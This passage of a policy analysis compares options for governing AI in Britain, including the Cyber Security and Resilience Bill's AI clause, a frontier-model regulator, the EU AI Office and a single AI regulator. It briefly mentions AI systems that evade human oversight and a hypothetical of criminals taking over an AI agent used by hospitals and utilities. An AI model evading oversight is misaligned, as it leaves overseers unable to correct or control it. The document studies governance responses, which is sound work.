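| Regulator for frontier models | Legal power over developers | Dangerous models and unreported accidents | Harm from simpler AI, such as a scoring tool for job applicants |
| Single AI regulator | Legal power over AI in every field | Fields with no regulator; people with nowhere to complain | Overlaps with existing regulators, unless it replaces them |

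### Duties for the bodies that already exist

In 2023 the government postponed a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to its five AI principles. British courts have enforced a similar duty on equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken that duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. If Parliament passed the AI duty, a campaign group could sue a regulator that had ignored the principles.

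The police case also shows the limits of such a duty. The force had the software tested and later went back to using it. Many regulators must also have regard to economic growth, and a court would normally let them decide how to balance growth against the AI principles. The duty would not have helped Ofcom with Grok's standalone service either.

The coordinating body would have the duty to find gaps. *An Ethical AI Future*, by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, proposes an independent statutory body to bring the sector regulators together, perhaps by leading the DRCF. The body would make sure that regulators put AI principles in their business plans and had enough money to carry them out. It would also identify and fill gaps and address overlaps. Policy Connect wants the body to have strong regulatory authority, but Parliament could create the duty to find gaps without adopting the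 rest of the plan.

British climate law requires the independent Climate Change Committee to report to Parliament every year on the government's progress, and ministers must reply by a fixed date. A coordinating body for AI could have a similar duty to publish a yearly list of uses that no regulator covered and recommend a regulator for each. Ministers would have to accept or reject its recommendations. This duty would have required someone to write the assessment of gaps across AI that Narayan said he had not seen.

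The duty would help most when regulators are each waiting for another to act. In the loan-screening example, the coordinating body could name the FCA or the EHRC as the lead, and a regulator that then did nothing would have to explain why. The duty would help less when ministers already know about a gap and fail to close it, as with the chatbots that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover.

Computer Weekly reported that regulators at the February hearing on human rights favoured a coordinating body, with stronger ways for them to work together, over a single super-regulator. Few organisations would volunteer to lose authority, so their preference is weak evidence about which arrangement works best. But it suggests that they would cooperate with a stronger coordinating body, at least if it were independent of government.

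### The cyber bill and the power to direct

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister give orders to a group of sector regulators. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Policy Statement* (2025) set out the government's plans in April 2025. The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).

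The bill amends regulations from 2018 that already work much like a hub-and-spoke system for overseeing AI would. About twelve regulators check the cyber security of essential services in their own fields. They include Ofgem for energy, the Civil Aviation Authority for air transport, the Drinking Water Inspectorate for water and Ofcom for parts of the internet's infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre advises them but cannot give them orders. The bill would extend the regulations to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems.

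Ministers could set priorities that all these regulators would have to take into account. They could also give proportionate orders to a regulator, or to a firm it oversees, where national security required it. When the government introduced the bill, it gave the examples of ordering an organisation to monitor its systems more closely or to isolate a high-risk system. Under that version, a firm that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

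If criminals learned how to take over an AI agent used by hospitals, water companies and airports, each regulator would currently decide separately what to do, and one might act days after another. Under the bill, a minister could tell all the regulators to act that afternoon, or order the organisations using the agent to disconnect it.

This power would not let the minister coordinate AI oversight in general. The FCA and the EHRC are not among the twelve regulators, and the minister could not use a power over network security to order an investigation into a biased hiring tool. A direction also could not give a regulator powers it lacked.

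Parliament has good reason to keep the power narrow, because regulators sometimes have to investigate the government. If the EHRC wanted to examine the tax authority's AI checks on child benefit, a minister with a general power of direction could tell it to look at something else. The national security condition lowers that risk, but ministers have considerable freedom to decide what national security requires.

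### The AI clause

Late in the bill's passage, the government decided to add AI. On 12 October 2026, it said it would explore changes to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the government would work out the details, including how to report near misses, with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators concerned. Narayan told Parliament that day that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

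A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government planned to consult industry and write secondary legislation afterwards.

Smith, who criticised the clause, describes a much broader power. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight one, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based, and ministers could use their new powers against it. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a clause can permit more than ministers currently plan to do. Developers will not know what they have to do until the secondary legislation appears.

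According to Smith, whether the government can act on a developer depends on who uses its model. The online shop that an agent broke into in the earlier example does not provide an essential service, so the break-in alone might not bring the agent's developer under the clause. If a power company used one of the same developer's models, the government might be able to inspect the developer. A developer that sold nothing to essential services could fall outside the clause, even if its internal tests were more dangerous. Open-weight developers may not even know that a power company uses their models, and ministers would find it hard to penalise one with no business in Britain.

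Smith also objects that ministers tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left roughly one day for debate. This objection is serious because ministers will fill in the details of the power later. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and still describes the bill as going through Parliament four days later, so it was close to becoming law. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, from the aerospace and defence trade body ADS Group, reports that the bill will take effect in phases once passed and that many of its measures need secondary legislation.

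PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to pause frontier development, identified some of the bill's weaknesses in evidence to MPs before the clause existed. The group pointed out that the bill judged an incident's seriousness by its size, such as how many people it affected and for how long. An AI system that controls part of a power network might fail in a way nobody has seen before but cause little damage because an engineer notices in time. The operator might then have no duty to report the failure, and another operator with the same system would get no warning.

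PauseAI UK proposed that operators report new kinds of AI failure, and that the national cyber incident team pass the technical details to AISI within 72 hours. This coordination would be useful whether or not one supports pausing AI, because the people who test models would learn how they fail in use. The group was even more concerned that the bill did not require operators to be able to switch off a compromised AI system or to have a replacement for it. An operator without a replacement might keep a dangerous system running to avoid a blackout.

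Regulators will also need staff to do this work. According to ADS Group, the bill would let them recover the full cost of their cyber regulation from industry and require them to show how they spent the money. A regulator of AI could charge fees in the same way, although these would burden small firms more than large ones.

Some politicians want a stronger power than the October clause. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. It also covers the argument that British firms must rely less on foreign technology. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such powers would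 be useful in an emergency, but ministers would still need someone with access to the models to tell them that an emergency had begun.

### A regulator for frontier models

A regulator for frontier models would have that access by law. It could close most of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in November, if Parliament let it obtain models for testing, demand evidence of safety, collect incident reports and halt a release. The committee also raised the possibility of a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It thought regulation might have to work alongside new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

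In its summary, the committee does not assign these powers to a particular body, but it insists that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. A regulator could still apply limits set by ministers, as a food regulator might enforce a legal limit on a toxin without choosing the limit.

Parliament could give the powers to AISI, which already has the specialists. But developers that share unfinished models with AISI's scientists may be less open if AISI can fine them. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the safety rules. A frontier regulator could likewise request tests from AISI and handle enforcement itself. However, if AISI had to pass on everything it learned, developers would have little reason to be more open with it than with the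 regulator.

A frontier regulator could also help sector regulators, which have little power over developers. If the FCA suspected that a bank's loan tool was biased because of the underlying model, it could ask the frontier regulator to question the developer. The FCA would still have to judge how the bank used the model. Neither regulator would cover a simple scoring tool used by an employer outside finance, because the tool would not be a frontier model and the FCA oversees financial firms.

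### The EU AI Office

The EU has had a regulator of this kind since 2024. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and leaves most products built on general-purpose models to national authorities. The table compares its legal position with some of the powers missing in Britain. (Formally, most of these powers belong to the Commission.)

| Task | Position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Obtain a model for testing | The Office can demand access and appoint outside experts |
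| Learn about accidents | Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents |
| Stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market |
| Punish a breach | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Control training and internal use | Limited, because the act largely excludes research and testing before release |

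The last row matters most for the accidents of 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, so officials may hear about a powerful model before it goes on sale. But the Office has a much weaker basis for stopping an experiment with a model that the developer has not offered in Europe.

The act also connects the Office to national authorities. If an authority investigating a high-risk product cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the Office for help. Britain lacks this connection in the loan-screening example. The connection works only if the national authorities are ready, and many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for designating theirs.

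The Office's main achievement so far is a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that do not sign must still obey the act, so the Office keeps its authority over Meta.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so the Office's record is better evidence of how it persuades companies than of how it punishes them. The Office is not fully independent either. It is part of the EU's executive and also promotes the development and use of AI, so it has the same mix of aims as Japan's Headquarters. In 2025 it had about 125 staff, only some of whom worked on the safety of the most powerful models.

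### A single AI regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill that would create a single, independent regulator. The regulator would monitor harm from AI and be the main place for people to raise concerns. It would also write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and penalise organisations that broke the rules. The bill would require prior approval for high-risk systems and impose lighter duties on low-risk ones. Ministers would consult the public on which uses to ban.

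These powers would cover the whole life of an AI system. Developers, firms that modified a system and organisations that used it would each have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The steps would depend on the organisation's role and how serious the risk was. This addresses the committee's complaint that developers pass on liability, a problem that a regulator limited to frontier models would only partly solve.

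The committee's regulator would have legal powers that AISI lacks, but it would still need people with AISI's skills. If it recruited its own testers, it might hire them from AISI or other regulators, which would not increase the number of people in Britain who can test models.

It is less clear how the new body would fit with the ICO, the FCA and other regulators. A "central point of contact" sounds like it would work alongside them rather than replace them. The bank with the loan-screening tool would then have another regulator to satisfy, and the bill would have to specify which regulator led. If the new body took over their AI work, it would have to acquire their expertise, such as what a nuclear inspector knows about a missed weld flaw. Parliament could avoid much of this conflict by making the new body directly responsible for fields such as hiring, which have no regulator, and letting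 it act elsewhere when a sector regulator asked it to or failed to act.

Committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines at the February hearing. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, even though medicines also raise questions about privacy and human rights. The comparison works well for an AI product with a definite purpose, such as a program that reads chest scans, but less well for a general-purpose model. The medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, but a developer cannot list everything people will do with a chatbot.

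Prior approval would also need many more staff than advice does. The DRCF's advice service was slow even though few firms applied. A new regulator could work faster because it would not need four organisations to agree on each answer, but it would probably have far more applications to handle.

Centralizing AI oversight also makes it depend on one institution. While Taiwan's communications regulator had no commissioners, the health ministry could still classify medical AI. If political deadlock had instead left a single AI regulator without commissioners, much of the country's AI oversight would have stopped.

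### What Britain tried in finance

Britain has already tried dividing responsibility for system-wide financial risk among three bodies. Under arrangements the government announced in 1997, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms, the Bank of England monitored the stability of the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for legislation and public money. A written agreement described their roles, and officials from all three sat on a standing committee.

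The arrangement failed its first severe test. In September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran short of funding, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee later criticised the three authorities for lacking clear leadership. The Bank of England could see dangers across the financial system but had few tools to reduce them. The FSA had those tools but concentrated on individual firms. A supervisor would repeat the FSA's mistake if it checked banks separately without asking whether they share an AI model.

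Britain already had a single regulator for most of finance, the FSA. The government had created it to replace about nine earlier bodies, and it did not get its full powers until December 2001, more than four years after the announcement. The FSA's own review later found serious failings in how it had supervised Northern Rock. Merging the regulators had not ensured that anyone looked at the system as a whole, or even that the FSA supervised each bank well.

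After the crisis, Parliament replaced the FSA with two regulators and gave the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee a duty to watch the whole financial system. The committee, which got its statutory powers in 2013, can recommend that the Treasury bring unregulated activities under regulation. It can also order both regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgages, but Parliament must approve each tool in advance and the committee cannot direct an order at a specific firm.

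The committee has often managed without giving orders. In 2014 it recommended that no more than 15 percent of new mortgages should go to people borrowing at least 4.5 times their income, and the regulators introduced the limit. This suggests that having the power to give orders can make a committee's advice more effective, even when it doesn't use that power. The committee also had other advantages, because the heads of both regulators sit on it and the Bank of England supplies its analysis.

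In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined the risk from pension funds' borrowing, but it had no power to direct the Pensions Regulator, which oversees the schemes. In September 2022 a fall in government bond prices forced many of these funds to sell bonds to raise cash. The sales pushed prices down further, and the Bank had to buy bonds to stop the spiral. In 2023 the committee recommended that the Pensions Regulator have a remit to consider financial stability.

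A similar committee for AI could bring together the heads of the main regulators and some independent experts. It might order regulators to survey which models their firms use, or to collect incident reports in the same format, without telling them how to decide a case. This would threaten regulators' independence less than giving a minister the power to direct them. But the committee's orders would achieve less than those of the Financial Policy Committee. Financial regulators already have strong powers over the banks that cause most of the risk in their field, whereas no British regulator has comparable power over a frontier developer. An AI committee would therefore need a regulator of frontier developers among its members before it could do much about the models themselves.

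### Whether a national law would cost Britain access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December because Britain could lose access to the leading models. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he defended Britain's reliance on sector-based oversight. Constantin's *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026) reports that he thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

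Officials' fear that AISI would lose its early access to models is a separate issue from whether hospitals and banks can buy the latest ones. AISI needs to examine a model before anyone can buy it, and a developer could refuse to allow that but still sell the model in Britain.

Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. For sales, that is a good answer if British customers are worth the cost of complying. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company might accept conditions from the EU that it would refuse from Britain. Britain could make its conditions cheaper to meet by accepting the safety documents that developers already prepare for the EU's AI Office.

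Byrne's answer is weaker for AISI, but avoiding legislation has not protected AISI either. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites press reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time. The episode also partly supports Reynolds, because a government that can block AISI's access once could do so again over a law it disliked.

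Developers may be less opposed to rules than Reynolds assumes. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed and worried about the lack of guardrails. A company that wants safety rules for itself and its competitors has less reason to leave a country that introduces them. But Burnham was describing support for global guardrails. A developer can favour those and still oppose a British law that its competitors abroad do not have to follow.

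Reynolds's argument applies to legal powers over developers, but not to a duty on regulators to follow common principles, a duty to find gaps, or a committee that directs regulators, since none of these would by itself put conditions on an American company. Parliament could pass a law containing a power to test models, which ministers could bring into force only if a company refused to cooperate with AISI. Developers would then have a reason to keep cooperating, and ministers would not have to draft a law after a refusal.
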